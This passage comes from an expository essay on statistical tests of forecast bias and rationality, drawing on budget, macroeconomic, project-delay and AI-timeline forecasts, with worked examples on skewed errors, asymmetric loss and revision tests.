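The same approach also avoids the feedback problem. Campbell and Dufour's *Exact Nonparametric Orthogonality and Random Walk Tests* (1995) checks whether errors are related to earlier information by multiplying each error by that information and counting the positive products. The information must first be centred, for example by subtracting the median of the values seen so far. Because this centring uses only what the forecaster already knew, a new, unpredictable error is still equally likely to be positive or negative.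 In Campbell and Ghysels's simulations with strong feedback, the sign and rank versions rejected at the intended rate, unlike the regression test.

### The Canadian and US budgets

Campbell and Ghysels applied the tests to twelve Canadian series, including spending, revenue and the deficit. The regression test for a non-zero mean error found bias in seven, one at the looser 10% level. The sign test found bias in only two, spending on income security (such as pensions and family allowances) and revenue from corporate tax, both of which the department had overestimated. In the other five, the Wilcoxon test rejected but the sign test did not. Campbell and Ghysels took this to mean that the errors were asymmetric, with no median bias. In their conclusion, they saw little reason to be concerned about the department's forecasts and mentioned strong evidence of bias only for corporate tax.

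This is too reassuring. The Wilcoxon test can reject when the sign test doesn't because the errors are asymmetric, but also because it has more power. The six errors above gave the same combination of results, and they could easily come from a symmetric distribution centred on three years. With 17 forecasts, a one-sided sign test needs 13 errors on the same side to reject. If a department overestimated a tax 70% of the time, the test would detect this in only about 39% of such records. However, twelve tests at the 5% level would produce 0.6 false rejections on average even if no series were biased, so the two rejections are not overwhelming evidence of bias. Campbell and Ghysels acknowledged that they could have been more assertive with a longer sample.

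Their study of the US president's budget, *Federal Budget Projections* (1995), supported the earlier regression results more often. The sign and rank tests confirmed bias in the spending projections but found it in fewer revenue series than the regressions had. They also gave more support to the view that the projections left available information unused. Later budget forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff seem to have been less biased. *Fiscal Surprises at the FOMC* reports limited evidence of bias in them, mostly from before 1993.

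### Skewed delays

The mean and the median are equal when errors are symmetric, but delays usually aren't. A project that should take a year can finish ten years late but can't finish more than a year early.

Suppose the slip ratio R, the actual wait divided by the predicted wait, is lognormal, which means that its logarithm is normal. Let the logarithm have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the events then come early and half late, so the median ratio is exactly 1. The average ratio is higher, because an event that takes twice the predicted time outweighs one that takes half. Averaging over the whole distribution, with σ now standing for the standard deviation of the logarithm, gives

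mean of R = e^(σ²/2) = e^0.5 ≈ 1.65.

A forecaster whose medians are all correct therefore shows an average overrun of about 65%. A sign test on such a record would raise false alarms at no more than its stated rate, however long the record. A t-test on the plain overruns would almost certainly find bias if the record were long enough. The results differ because the forecasts are unbiased for the median but biased for the mean.

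No single set of forecasts could satisfy both tests. To get the mean right, the forecaster would have to multiply every prediction by 1.65. Only 31% of events would then come late, and with 20 forecasts, a sign test for excessive caution would flag the forecaster 38% of the time.

The mean matters more when someone has to plan for a total. In an example from Bernhardsson, three tasks each have a median duration of one week and a σ of 1. Their expected total is 4.95 weeks, because means add. The median total is 3.98 weeks, because one long delay is enough to push the total past three weeks, so a planner who adds the three correct medians will usually be late.

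Skewness also distorts the t-test when the analyst wants to test the mean. Reineke and colleagues drew records of ten from a strongly right-skewed distribution and tested a true hypothesis about its mean at the 5% level. The test for a higher mean rejected 1.4% of the time, and the test for a lower mean rejected 13.2% of the time. Most short records contain no extreme delay, so their average and spread are both low, which makes a correct forecaster look too cautious. An extreme delay, when one occurs, raises the estimated noise along with the average. A t-test on a short record of delays with a long right tail will therefore indicate optimism too rarely and excessive caution too often.

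A forecaster may have meant the mode, the single most likely value, rather than the mean or the median. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) notes that economic surveys generally ask for a single number without specifying which kind. It examined income expectations collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and rejected the hypothesis that they were rational forecasts of the mean or of the median, but did not reject it for the mode. In the lognormal example, the mode of the slip ratio is only 0.37. Someone who correctly stated the most likely duration would be late 84% of the time, and the sign test would indicate optimism in 92% of records of 20 forecasts. The analyst therefore needs to know which value the forecaster was asked for, or which one readers understood the forecast to mean. A forecast with a stated confidence, such as an 80% chance by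 2030, removes this ambiguity and needs a different test.

### When taking logarithms helps

If the logarithms of the slip ratios are symmetrically distributed, their mean and median are equal. The t-test, the Wilcoxon test and the sign test on the logarithms are then all tests of the same hypothesis, that the median ratio is 1. Taking logarithms doesn't affect the sign test, because a logarithm is positive exactly when the event was late. But it can change the Wilcoxon result, because a two-year delay on a one-year forecast then ranks above a three-year delay on a twenty-year forecast.

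Testing the logarithms resolves the disagreement in favor of the median. A forecaster who passes all three of these tests may still underestimate the average delay by a large factor. To assess the average, the analyst must also estimate σ.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Little of 106 software projects. The projects took twice as long as estimated on average, and their slip ratios looked lognormal. An average of 2 could arise if the estimates were correct medians and σ was 1.18, or if σ was 0.5 and the typical project took about 1.8 times its estimate. Only the second case would be median optimism. The worst of Little's projects took nearly seven times its estimate, which favours the second explanation, because under the first a set of 106 projects would contain at least one ratio above 10 about 93% of the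 time. The inference is less secure if the company cancelled its worst projects before they finished.

Taking logarithms doesn't always make errors normally distributed. In the software tasks that Bernhardsson analysed, the logarithms were centred near zero but had heavier tails than a normal distribution. The Wilcoxon and sign tests work well on such data, as the Cauchy simulations showed. But Bernhardsson's fitted model implies that the average ratio is infinite, in which case no test could estimate it, though he calls the model's correctness "a big if".

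Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the cost overruns of 5,392 IT projects followed a power law, in which extreme values become rarer much more slowly than under a normal distribution. Taking logarithms would not remove this kind of skewness. If a ratio follows a power law throughout its range, its logarithm follows an exponential distribution, which still has a long right tail and a mean 44% above its median, so the t-test and the sign test would still give different results. If delays behave like these costs, the sign test is the safest of the three tests for the median, and a short record provides very little information about the mean.

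### Dependence between errors

All these tests require that the signs of the errors don't influence one another, which is slightly weaker than full independence. Coleman notes that the sign test is valid if each new error has a median of zero, whatever the earlier errors were. Large errors may cluster, as they do in turbulent periods, as long as their direction remains unpredictable.

Shared surprises break this condition. Suppose an unbiased forecaster makes 20 forecasts with normal errors, and a common surprise gives every pair of errors a correlation of 0.5. The surprise changes the probability that each error is optimistic. At a correlation of exactly 0.5, that probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so every count of optimistic errors from 0 to 20 is equally likely. The chance of 15 or more is therefore 6/21, or 29%, compared with 2.1% under the binomial formula. With five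 forecasts, the chance that all five are optimistic is one in six. The effective sample size for the 20 forecasts is only about two, and no method of counting signs can recover the lost information.

Coleman calls independence a very strong and often unrealistic assumption, but says that violating it may have little effect. His own application makes the second claim doubtful. He tested population projections for the 50 US states, pooled over several starting years, and treated each state as a separate forecast, but a national change in birth rates would move most of the 50 errors in the same direction. Similarly, in 1992 the department substantially overestimated every revenue series in the Canadian budget.

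Discarding overlapping forecasts, the remedy described earlier, reduces the ten three-year forecasts to four errors, too few for the sign test to give a significant result. Getting five errors would take thirteen years of annual forecasts, and all five would have to be optimistic for the result to be significant.

An analyst can test for serial dependence directly, using the exact tests Dufour developed in *Rank Tests for Serial Dependence* (1981). The simplest version multiplies each error by the previous one and counts the positive products. About half should be positive if the errors are independent with a median of zero. But bias also makes positive products more common. If 80% of a forecaster's errors are optimistic and all are independent, 68% of the products will be positive. Campbell and Ghysels found signs of correlation between successive errors in five of the twelve Canadian series,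 including corporate tax, for which they reported the strongest evidence of bias. Both corporate tax results could be explained by a lasting bias or by unbiased forecasts with errors that persisted from year to year.

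## Why a biased forecast can still be rational, 2005 to 2011

A forecaster who knows the odds perfectly may still prefer to err in one direction, because errors in the other direction have worse consequences. So even if a longer record had shown that Canada's Department of Finance tended to overestimate corporate tax, this would not prove that its forecasters had misjudged the economy.

The mean-error test and the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression both assume that forecasters try to minimise their average squared error. Under that assumption, the best forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes, and the errors should average zero. If they don't, the forecaster may have used information badly or may have been minimising something else. A test of bias is therefore also a test of the assumed loss function, which describes how bad a forecaster considers an error of each size and direction. Keane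 and Runkle conceded in 1990 that biased forecasts could be rational if forecasters had a different loss function. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) examined how much this matters in practice.

### A family of loss functions

Elliott and colleagues replaced squared error with a family of loss functions:

L(e) = α|e|^p if e is positive,
L(e) = (1 − α)|e|^p if e is negative.

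Here e is the outcome minus the forecast, so when the forecast is a date, e is positive if the event comes late. The exponent p determines how fast the loss grows with the size of the error. A two-year miss produces twice the loss of a one-year miss when p = 1, and four times the loss when p = 2. The asymmetry parameter α lies between 0 and 1 and sets the relative weight of late and early events. At α = 0.5, both have the same weight, and setting p = 2 as well gives the squared error of the standard tests. At α = 0.25, an event that comes early produces three times the loss of one that comes equally late, because 0.75/0.25 = 3.

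Forecasts that are too high and forecasts that are too low commonly have unequal costs. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (2002), gives the example of a firm predicting demand for a product. The firm loses sales and customers if its forecast is too low, and pays to make and store goods that nobody buys if it is too high. There is no reason for these costs to be equal.

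### Why the best forecast may not be the median

When p = 1, the best forecast is a quantile. The 25% quantile of a date, for example, is the date by which the event has a 25% chance of happening, and the median is the 50% quantile.

To see why, let F(f) be the probability that the event happens before the forecast date f, and consider moving f one day later. If the event comes after f, the error shrinks by a day and the forecaster saves α. If it comes before f, the error grows by a day and the forecaster pays an extra 1 − α. Moving the date is worthwhile until the expected saving equals the expected cost:

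α × [1 − F(f)] = (1 − α) × F(f).

This simplifies to F(f) = α, so the best forecast is the α-quantile. It is the median only when α is 0.5.

For example, a factory has ordered a machine that is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next twelve months, and the manager knows this. The manager has to predict a date and have trained operators ready by then. Each month the operators wait for the machine costs $1 million, but each month the machine sits idle without operators costs $3 million.

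| Predicted arrival (month) | Chance that the machine comes later | Expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 6.0 |
| 4 | 67% | 4.7 |
| 3 | 75% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.7 |
| 0 | 100% | 6.0 |

The manager should predict month 3. The machine will then come late 75% of the time, and on average it will come three months after the predicted date. These forecasts are optimistic, but the manager hasn't made a mistake. A t-test on ten independent forecasts of this kind would find significant optimism about four times in five. If the two costs were reversed, the best prediction would be month 9, and the machine would come early 75% of the time.

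With p = 2, the best forecast also depends on the sizes of the possible errors, and it satisfies

mean error = (1 − 2α) × (mean absolute error).

The right-hand side is zero only if α is 0.5 or the forecasts are perfect. An imperfect forecaster with lopsided costs should therefore have a non-zero average error.

### Forecasts of US output

Elliott and colleagues applied this idea to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using predictions from 1968 to 2004 of next-quarter growth in nominal US output, which includes inflation. Only 108 of the 512 forecasters made at least 20 usable forecasts. Of these, 90 underpredicted growth on average, and the average shortfall across all 108 was 0.6 percentage points at an annual rate. The forecasters were therefore too cautious rather than too optimistic, but the same argument applies in either direction.

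Under squared error loss, the test rejected unbiasedness at the 5% level for 29 of the 108 forecasters, when chance alone would produce about five rejections. This count used fully revised output data. It fell to 10 with figures published sooner after each quarter, so the choice of outcome data explained much of the apparent bias, even without assuming asymmetric loss.

Elliott and colleagues then kept p at 2 and tested whether the forecasters had made good use of available information, such as their own previous errors. They tried seven sets of information with both versions of the output data. With α fixed at 0.5, the test rejected rationality at the 5% level for 19 to 59 forecasters. With α fitted to each forecaster, it rejected rationality for 3 to 14, fairly close to the five expected if all were rational.

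The asymmetry needed was also modest. Most estimates of α lay between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, the loss from overpredicting growth is one and a half times the loss from underpredicting it by the same amount, which is easy to believe for a bank or a manufacturer.

If forecasters are biased because one kind of error is worse for them than the other, the bias should vary with their jobs. Elliott and colleagues checked this in the Livingston survey, which records where its participants work. At the 10% level, they rejected rationality under symmetric loss for six of 15 forecasters in banking, one of 12 in industry and none of six academics. This fits the idea that academics have less reason to favour one kind of error, but the groups are very small. If six rejections were spread at random among the 21 bankers and academics, all six would fall on bankers about 9% of the time.

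The count of 90 cautious forecasters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them predicted the same quarters and were surprised by the same events, such as rises in inflation.

### The problem with a free parameter

An analyst who can choose α after seeing the errors can explain almost any constant bias. In the earlier example of ten forecasts, six events came late by a total of 20 years, and four came early by a total of 8. With p = 2 and only the average error to explain, the estimate of α is the early events' share of the total absolute error, which is 8/28, or 0.286. The record is then exactly what a rational forecaster would produce if an early event were 2.5 times as bad as an equally late one. The formula confirms this, since (1 − 2 × 0.286) × 2.8 years gives the observed average of 1.2 years.

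The same explanation would also fit a worse record. If every event had come a year later, the average error would be 2.2 years, and α would fall to 0.13. Some value of α between 0 and 1 fits any record unless all its errors are in the same direction.

Rationality becomes testable again if the same α has to explain more than the average. Suppose the forecaster made five of the ten forecasts after good news, with errors of +5, +5, +4, +1 and −1 years, and the other five after bad news, with errors of +3, +2, −2, −2 and −3. The estimate of α is 0.06 for the first five and 0.58 for the rest. After good news, the forecaster would have to lose 15 times as much from early events as from late ones, but after bad news, less from early events than from late ones. A forecaster with a stable loss function would be unlikely to show such a pattern in a long record, so it would suggest that the forecaster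 overreacts to news. Elliott and colleagues use a test that rejects rationality if no single α is compatible with all the information in the test.

With five forecasts in each group, though, the difference could easily be due to chance. Elliott and colleagues warn that their test probably has low power on records as short as those of most survey participants. The low rejection rate once α is free could therefore mean either that the forecasters had asymmetric loss functions or that the test was too weak to detect their mistakes.

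Asymmetric costs can also keep the standard tests from detecting a mistake. If the factory manager wrongly believed that the machine would arrive between months 3 and 15, he or she would forecast month 6, the 25% quantile of that range. The errors would average zero, so the manager would appear unbiased, but the expected cost would be $6 million instead of $4.5 million. Elliott and colleagues calculate that a bias of 3.5 standard errors could go almost undetected in this way if the costs were asymmetric enough.

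*Testable implications of forecast optimality* develops an alternative that assumes less about the loss function and more about the outcomes. For example, if the uncertainty never changes and the loss depends only on the error, a rational forecaster's bias should be constant, whatever the shape of the loss function. An analyst could then look for changes in the bias without estimating α. But uncertainty about the economy or a new technology changes, and a short record gives little information about how much.

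### Over-optimistic government budgets

Governments often have reasons to prefer optimistic forecasts. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries and found the forecasts too optimistic on average about both budgets and economic growth.

| Years ahead | Average budget error (% of GDP) | Approximate spread of budget errors (% of GDP) | Average growth error (percentage points) |
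|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

The bias in budget forecasts varied widely between countries. US and British forecasts made three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP. This was roughly the size of their actual deficits, so both governments were in effect repeatedly predicting that their deficits would disappear. Forecasts in South Africa, Canada and New Zealand were too pessimistic on average.

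Frankel suggests that bias grows with the horizon because greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. Asymmetric losses would also make it grow, since a quantile lies further from the mean when outcomes are more spread out, but the bias should then grow in proportion to the spread. In the table, the budget bias is more than seven times as large at three years as at one, while the spread is only about 1.4 times as large. If losses are linear and errors are normal, the loss from a forecast that is too gloomy would have to be 1.15 times the loss from one that is equally too hopeful at one year, and 2.1 times at three years. A single loss ratio therefore doesn't fit both horizons, though the comparison is rough because fewer countries published three-year forecasts.

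Some of the apparent bias may also be bad luck. Many of the European three-year records cover only 2001 to 2009, and the global recession of 2008 and 2009 worsened every budget at once. Frankel's main regressions allow for correlated errors within a country but not for a shock that hits all the countries together, so their standard errors are probably too small. Even with those standard errors, the one-year budget bias isn't statistically significant when output is at its normal level.

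Governments have an incentive to predict healthy budgets because doing so lets them avoid cutting spending or raising taxes. In 2001, the White House predicted surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years. Frankel says this forecast helped persuade Congress to approve tax cuts and higher spending. The ten-year outlook soon became a deficit of about the same size.

Budget rules can strengthen the incentive to forecast optimistically. Under the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact, countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. Frankel found that official forecasts in these countries were especially over-optimistic during booms. Errors in their two-year and three-year budget forecasts rose by about half a percent of GDP for each percentage point that output was above trend. He argues that governments met their targets by changing their forecasts instead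 of their policies.

A later comparison with private forecasts supports this. Frankel and Schreger found that euro governments avoided forecasting deficits above the legal limit of 3% between 1999 and 2007, while private forecasters did not. This is better evidence than the average errors, because both groups faced the same recessions and bad luck can't easily explain why only the governments' forecasts stayed under the limit.

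Forecasters can also have an incentive to be pessimistic. Canada overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004, and Frankel suggests that it may have been trying to reduce the risk of missing a balanced-budget target.

Frankel recommends taking forecasts away from the officials who benefit from them, as Chile did. Since 2000, panels of independent experts have estimated the Chilean economy's normal level of output and the long-run price of copper, its main export. Chile's official forecasts were not over-optimistic, even in booms. But the study's Chilean record runs from 1977 to 2009, mostly before the panels existed, so we can't conclude from the overall average that the panels removed a bias. The forecasts made one year ahead also underestimated the budget balance by an average of 1.4% of GDP, a much larger bias than the 0.2% for all 33 countries.

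### Forecasts, targets and sales statements

Frankel mentions that the errors may also arise because a published budget forecast is really a target. Officials may know that spending tends to exceed plans and still choose an ambitious figure because they expect it to produce a better result than a realistic one.

Suppose four engineers each announce that a bridge will take two years, and bridges like theirs typically take three. They could have four different reasons:

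- **Honest error:** the engineer sincerely expects the bridge to take two years, and is wrong.
- **Chosen quantile:** the engineer expects three years but announces a date with only a 25% chance of being met, because an early finish would be expensive if the connecting roads weren't ready.
- **Target:** the engineer expects three years but hopes that a two-year deadline will make the builders work faster.
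- **Sales statement:** the engineer expects three years but says two because the city wouldn't pay for a three-year project.

If all four engineers keep doing this, their records could be identical, with a typical slip ratio of 1.5. An analyst would then need evidence other than the errors to tell the engineers apart, however long the records were.

The simplest remedy is to ask forecasters which quantile their dates represent. If an engineer says that each of 20 bridges has a 25% chance of being finished by the announced date, the expected number of late bridges is 15. That number would be significant evidence of optimism (p = 0.021) if the dates were supposed to be medians. To show that the engineer was optimistic even in giving a 25% chance, the analyst would need 19 late bridges out of 20. With only ten bridges, even ten late ones would not be significant, since this would happen 5.6%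 of the time if the 25% chance were accurate.

Knowing the consequences of forecast errors would help in a similar way. If a contract specified the penalty for each month of delay and the bonus for each month saved, the analyst could calculate α before looking at the errors and test the forecasts against the corresponding quantile. Elliott and colleagues call for more data on the consequences of errors for this reason. Calculating α in advance would prevent the analyst from choosing a convenient value afterwards, provided that the contract covers the consequences that matter to the forecaster. An engineer, for example, may care more about reputation than the bonus.

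A third kind of evidence is a private forecast from the same person. If an engineer schedules three years internally but publicly announces two, the engineer didn't believe the announcement. This comparison is especially useful for short records because it doesn't depend on outcomes, so the analyst avoids the noise that makes forecast errors hard to interpret and doesn't have to wait for any bridge to be finished. If ten independent announcements all gave earlier dates than the internal schedules, a sign test on the differences would give a p-value of 0.001. The test would not show whether the announcements were quantiles, targets or sales statements, and the internal schedules might also be too optimistic.

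Someone who only wants to know when the bridge will open has to correct the announcement whatever the engineer's motive was. If similar projects typically take 1.5 times as long as announced, the obvious correction turns two years into three. But the motive affects how long that correction stays accurate. An honest forecaster may learn from past errors, which would make the old correction too large. If the engineer announced a chosen quantile of the possible completion times, the correction should grow with the project's uncertainty. A target may stop influencing the builders once everyone adds 50% to it, and the bridge may then take even longer.

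Corrections for sales statements can fail when the forecaster's incentives change. Frankel looked at countries in the five years before they joined the euro, when admission depended on their actual budget results. He found no sign of extra optimism in their budget forecasts, although their growth forecasts were too high. A correction estimated from those budget forecasts would probably have been too small after the countries joined.

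## Testing revisions before the outcome is known, 2012 to 2021

Most of the tests described so far compare forecasts with outcomes, so an analyst can't run them until the events happen. But many forecasters revise their predictions before then. A rational forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable, and an analyst can test for this without waiting for the outcome.

Suppose an economist predicts growth of 3.0% for 2030 and later cuts this to 2.7%, 2.4% and 2.1%. Each cut could be a sensible response to bad news. But if one cut usually follows another, the economist should have made a bigger cut the first time.

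Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this idea into a test. He called forecasts weakly efficient if their errors and revisions are uncorrelated with past revisions. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of his 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. The same surprises probably affected many of them, so the tests amount to fewer than 51 independent results, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

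Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, as if they disliked large, sudden changes. Goodwin and Tian (2017), in *A State Space Approach to Evaluate Multi-horizon Forecasts*, mention Nordhaus's suggestion that some forecasters may do this on purpose because they want a reputation for stability.

Slow updating can look like optimism in a short record. Suppose bad news lowers the correct growth forecast by one point a year for four years, and each year an economist closes only half the gap between the old forecast and the correct one. The forecast will end up 0.94 points too high. Four years of good news would leave it 0.94 points too low, so the errors would cancel in a long record that contained both.

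### Comparing forecasts made at different horizons

Patton and Timmermann developed tests for forecasters who predict each outcome several times, for example four, three, two and one quarters ahead, in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* (2011; journal version 2012). The tests check whether forecasts follow the patterns expected of rational forecasts as the outcome approaches.

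| Quantity | Pattern in rational forecasts | Needs the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Never rises as the outcome approaches | Yes |
| Variance of the forecasts | Never falls as the outcome approaches | No |
| Mean squared difference from the last forecast | Never rises as the outcome approaches | No |
| Variance of a revision | At most twice its covariance with the outcome | Yes, or the last forecast instead |

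The variance of the forecasts should rise as the target date approaches, because the forecaster learns more. Temperature forecasts for a day two weeks away should stay close to the seasonal average, while forecasts for tomorrow should vary almost as much as the temperature itself.

The covariance test checks whether the revisions contain too much noise. Suppose each revision is the sum of news, with variance N, and noise, with variance Z. The revision's variance is N + Z, but its covariance with the outcome is only N because the noise is unrelated to the outcome. The inequality is then N + Z ≤ 2N, which fails when the noise has a larger variance than the news.

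Patton and Timmermann also extended Mincer and Zarnowitz's regression. They regress the outcome A on the earliest forecast P and all the later revisions R₁ to R_k:

A = α + β₀P + β₁R₁ + … + β_kR_k + v.

If the forecasts are rational, α is 0 and every β is 1. A coefficient above 1 on a revision means the forecaster should have revised further.

The last forecast can replace the outcome in this regression too. A rational forecaster's last forecast differs from the earlier ones only because of news that the forecaster could not have predicted at the time, so the earlier forecasts should predict the last one without bias. The analyst then doesn't have to choose between first and revised versions of official data.

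Patton and Timmermann checked the tests on simulated records with 100 outcomes and four or eight forecasts of each, using the 10% significance level. When the forecasts were rational and covered four horizons, the inequality tests rejected too rarely, none of them more than 4% of the time. The new regression rejected close to the intended 10% of the time. A version of the Mincer-Zarnowitz test that estimates all the horizons together rejected far too often.

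They then added noise to the forecasts. When the noise was equally large at every horizon, the covariance test detected it in about 70% to 99% of records, while the other inequality tests had little power. When the noise grew with the horizon and the last forecast was used in place of the outcome, the covariance test detected it 72% of the time with four horizons and every time with eight. The new regression detected it 53% to 66% of the time with the last forecast, but only 9% to 11% with the outcome, no better than the false alarm rate. The last forecast works better because the outcome also includes a final surprise that nobody could have predicted.

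These results apply to 100 outcomes, far more than most forecasters have. Even a fairly long record can give unstable results. Patton and Timmermann rejected rationality for the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of growth and two measures of inflation, using 79 quarters of data. With 89 quarters, the overall conclusions stayed the same, but three of the five inequality-test rejections for one inflation measure disappeared.

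The tests that don't use outcomes can't detect optimism that is the same at every horizon. If a forecaster always predicts growth one point too high, the extra point cancels out of every revision. Patton and Timmermann acknowledge that such tests check only whether forecasts are consistent with one another. Someone could even pass them with rational forecasts of an artificial series unrelated to the economy.

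Revisions can reveal optimism that shrinks as the outcome approaches. If forecasts are on average two points too high a year ahead and half a point too high a quarter ahead, the average revision between them will be −1.5 points. Goodwin and Tian's model allows a separate bias at each horizon and treats revisions partly as corrections of that bias.

### Movement and uncertainty

Forecasts stated as probabilities allow a different test, because probabilities have a fixed scale from 0 to 1. A rational forecaster's probability for a fixed event is a martingale, so its expected next value equals its current value. A forecaster who expects to raise the probability next month should raise it now.

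Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, published in final form in 2021, used this property to work out how much a rational forecaster's probabilities should move. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a change from p to q, algebra gives

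(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The left-hand side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. The expected value of q is p, so the right-hand side is zero on average. No uncertainty is left once the forecaster knows the outcome, so the expected total movement up to that point equals the initial uncertainty, p(1 − p).

For example, suppose someone gives a 25% chance of two heads before seeing two coin tosses. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0% and stays there, so the movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

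Now suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a company will release a product by December, and changes this several times before the release:

| Old probability | New probability | Change | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | +0.20 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 40% | −0.30 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 80% | +0.40 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 60% | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 100% | +0.40 | 0.16 |
| **Total** | | **+0.50** | **0.49** |

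The expected movement was 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the observed movement of 0.49 was almost twice as large as expected. But this is weak evidence of a mistake. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% will exceed a movement of about 2.07 at most 5% of the time. They suspect from numerical work that the true cutoff is about 1.31, which is still well above the observed movement.

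Excess movement also can't show whether a forecaster is optimistic. Subtracting each probability in the table from 100% gives 50%, 30%, 60%, 20%, 40% and 0%. The movement is still 0.49, but now the product misses the deadline.

An analyst looking for optimism has to average the changes in probability, keeping their signs. A forecaster who is too optimistic about arrival dates starts with probabilities that are too high, so those probabilities should fall on average. Augenblick and Rabin's simulations show that the average-revision test and the movement test detect different mistakes. When a forecaster started at 60% instead of the correct 50% but updated properly, the average-revision test on 100 sequences detected the mistake 52% of the time, while the movement test did so only 6% of the time, about its false alarm rate. When the forecaster started correctly but overreacted to news, the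 movement test detected the mistake 62% of the time and the average-revision test only 3%.

Augenblick and Rabin studied 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. The excess seems to be a lasting individual trait, because people whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to have the same problem in the second half. Small reporting errors don't explain it well, since the errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points at a true belief of 50% to account for it.

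Augenblick and Rabin found smaller departures elsewhere. The baseball website Fangraphs estimates each team's chance of winning as a game unfolds, and its probabilities moved about 7% too little. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved about 5% too much, or about 1% too much excluding very small trades.

The volunteers' excess movement need not contradict Nordhaus's finding that forecasters react too slowly, because he studied different forecasts and the two tests measure different things. The organisers also paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, so the volunteers had less reason to protect a reputation for stability.

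### Why an unbiased date can keep slipping

Forecasts of new technologies are often dates. An unbiased forecaster's date can keep moving later, though people tend to become suspicious when this happens. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, however long people have already waited. The expected wait is ten years, so at the start of 2026 the expected year of arrival is 2035. If the event doesn't happen in 2026, the expected wait is still ten years, and the expected year of arrival moves to 2036.

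There is also a 10% chance that the event happens in 2026, which moves the date nine years earlier. The average revision is therefore

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 years.

An analyst who looks only at events that haven't happened yet will see only delays. The chance of five uneventful years in a row is 59%. Five delays out of five give a p-value of 0.031 in a sign test, so the test would wrongly find optimism 59% of the time. After ten uneventful years, which happen 35% of the time, the forecaster will have moved the date from 2035 to 2045 without making a mistake.

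Median dates cause a further problem. Medians don't have to be martingales, so even a perfectly rational forecaster's median can move later on average, including when the analyst counts the arrivals. In this example, the median year of arrival is 2032. It moves one year later if the event doesn't happen in 2026 and six years earlier if it does, so the average revision is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = +0.3 years.

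The movement test doesn't solve the problem for dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if the analyst doesn't know the scale of the possible outcomes, any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be highly likely for some rational forecaster. For example, a small chance of an extremely late arrival can greatly change the expected date. The expected squared revision should equal the expected fall in variance, but few forecasters publish the variance of their dates.

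A better quantity to test is the probability that the event will happen by a fixed date. The table compares an unbiased forecaster, who knows that the chance is 10% a year, with an optimist who thinks it is 20%.

| Probability of arrival by the end of 2035 | Unbiased forecaster | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of 2026 | 65.1% | 89.3% |
| After an uneventful 2026 | 61.3% | 86.6% |
| After arrival in 2026 | 100% | 100% |
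| Average after 2026, given the true 10% chance | 65.1% | 87.9% |
| Average revision | 0 | −1.3 points |

In an uneventful year, the unbiased forecaster's probability falls by 3.9 points and the optimist's by 2.7. An analyst who ignored arrivals would therefore think the unbiased forecaster was more optimistic. Following every event, whether or not it arrives, gives the correct answer. This approach can also use forecasts of events that haven't happened yet, which are censored (only a lower limit on the error is known).

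Testing revisions early still requires many events. After one year, an analyst would need more than 80 independent events like this one to have an 80% chance of detecting the optimist. With 20 such events, an analyst who waited until the end of 2035 would have about a 75% chance.

### Revisions of AI timelines

The AI Futures Project, a research group, regularly revises its forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities. One of these is the "automated coder", which it defines as when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason was a switch to a newer version of measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how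 long a coding task AI systems can complete. The group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

These dates moved earlier, unlike the slipping dates in the example. Time passed without an automated coder, which on its own should have pushed the dates later, but new evidence and changes to the group's model outweighed this. If the newer forecasts are right, the older ones were too cautious, but we can't tell from the revisions whether the newer ones are right.

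Two revisions in the same direction are also unremarkable, because two independent revisions would agree half the time if each were equally likely to move the forecast to an earlier or a later date. Lifland's revisions add little to Kokotajlo's because the two forecasters work together and rely on much of the same evidence.

The medians also leave out the probabilities that a proper test would need. Kokotajlo's probability of arrival by mid-2028 rose to 50%, but we can't work out from his earlier median what it rose from. If it was 35%, the movement was 0.15² = 0.0225, only about a tenth of the 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.23 that we would expect by the time the outcome was known. Even a revision of a year and a half could easily be rational.

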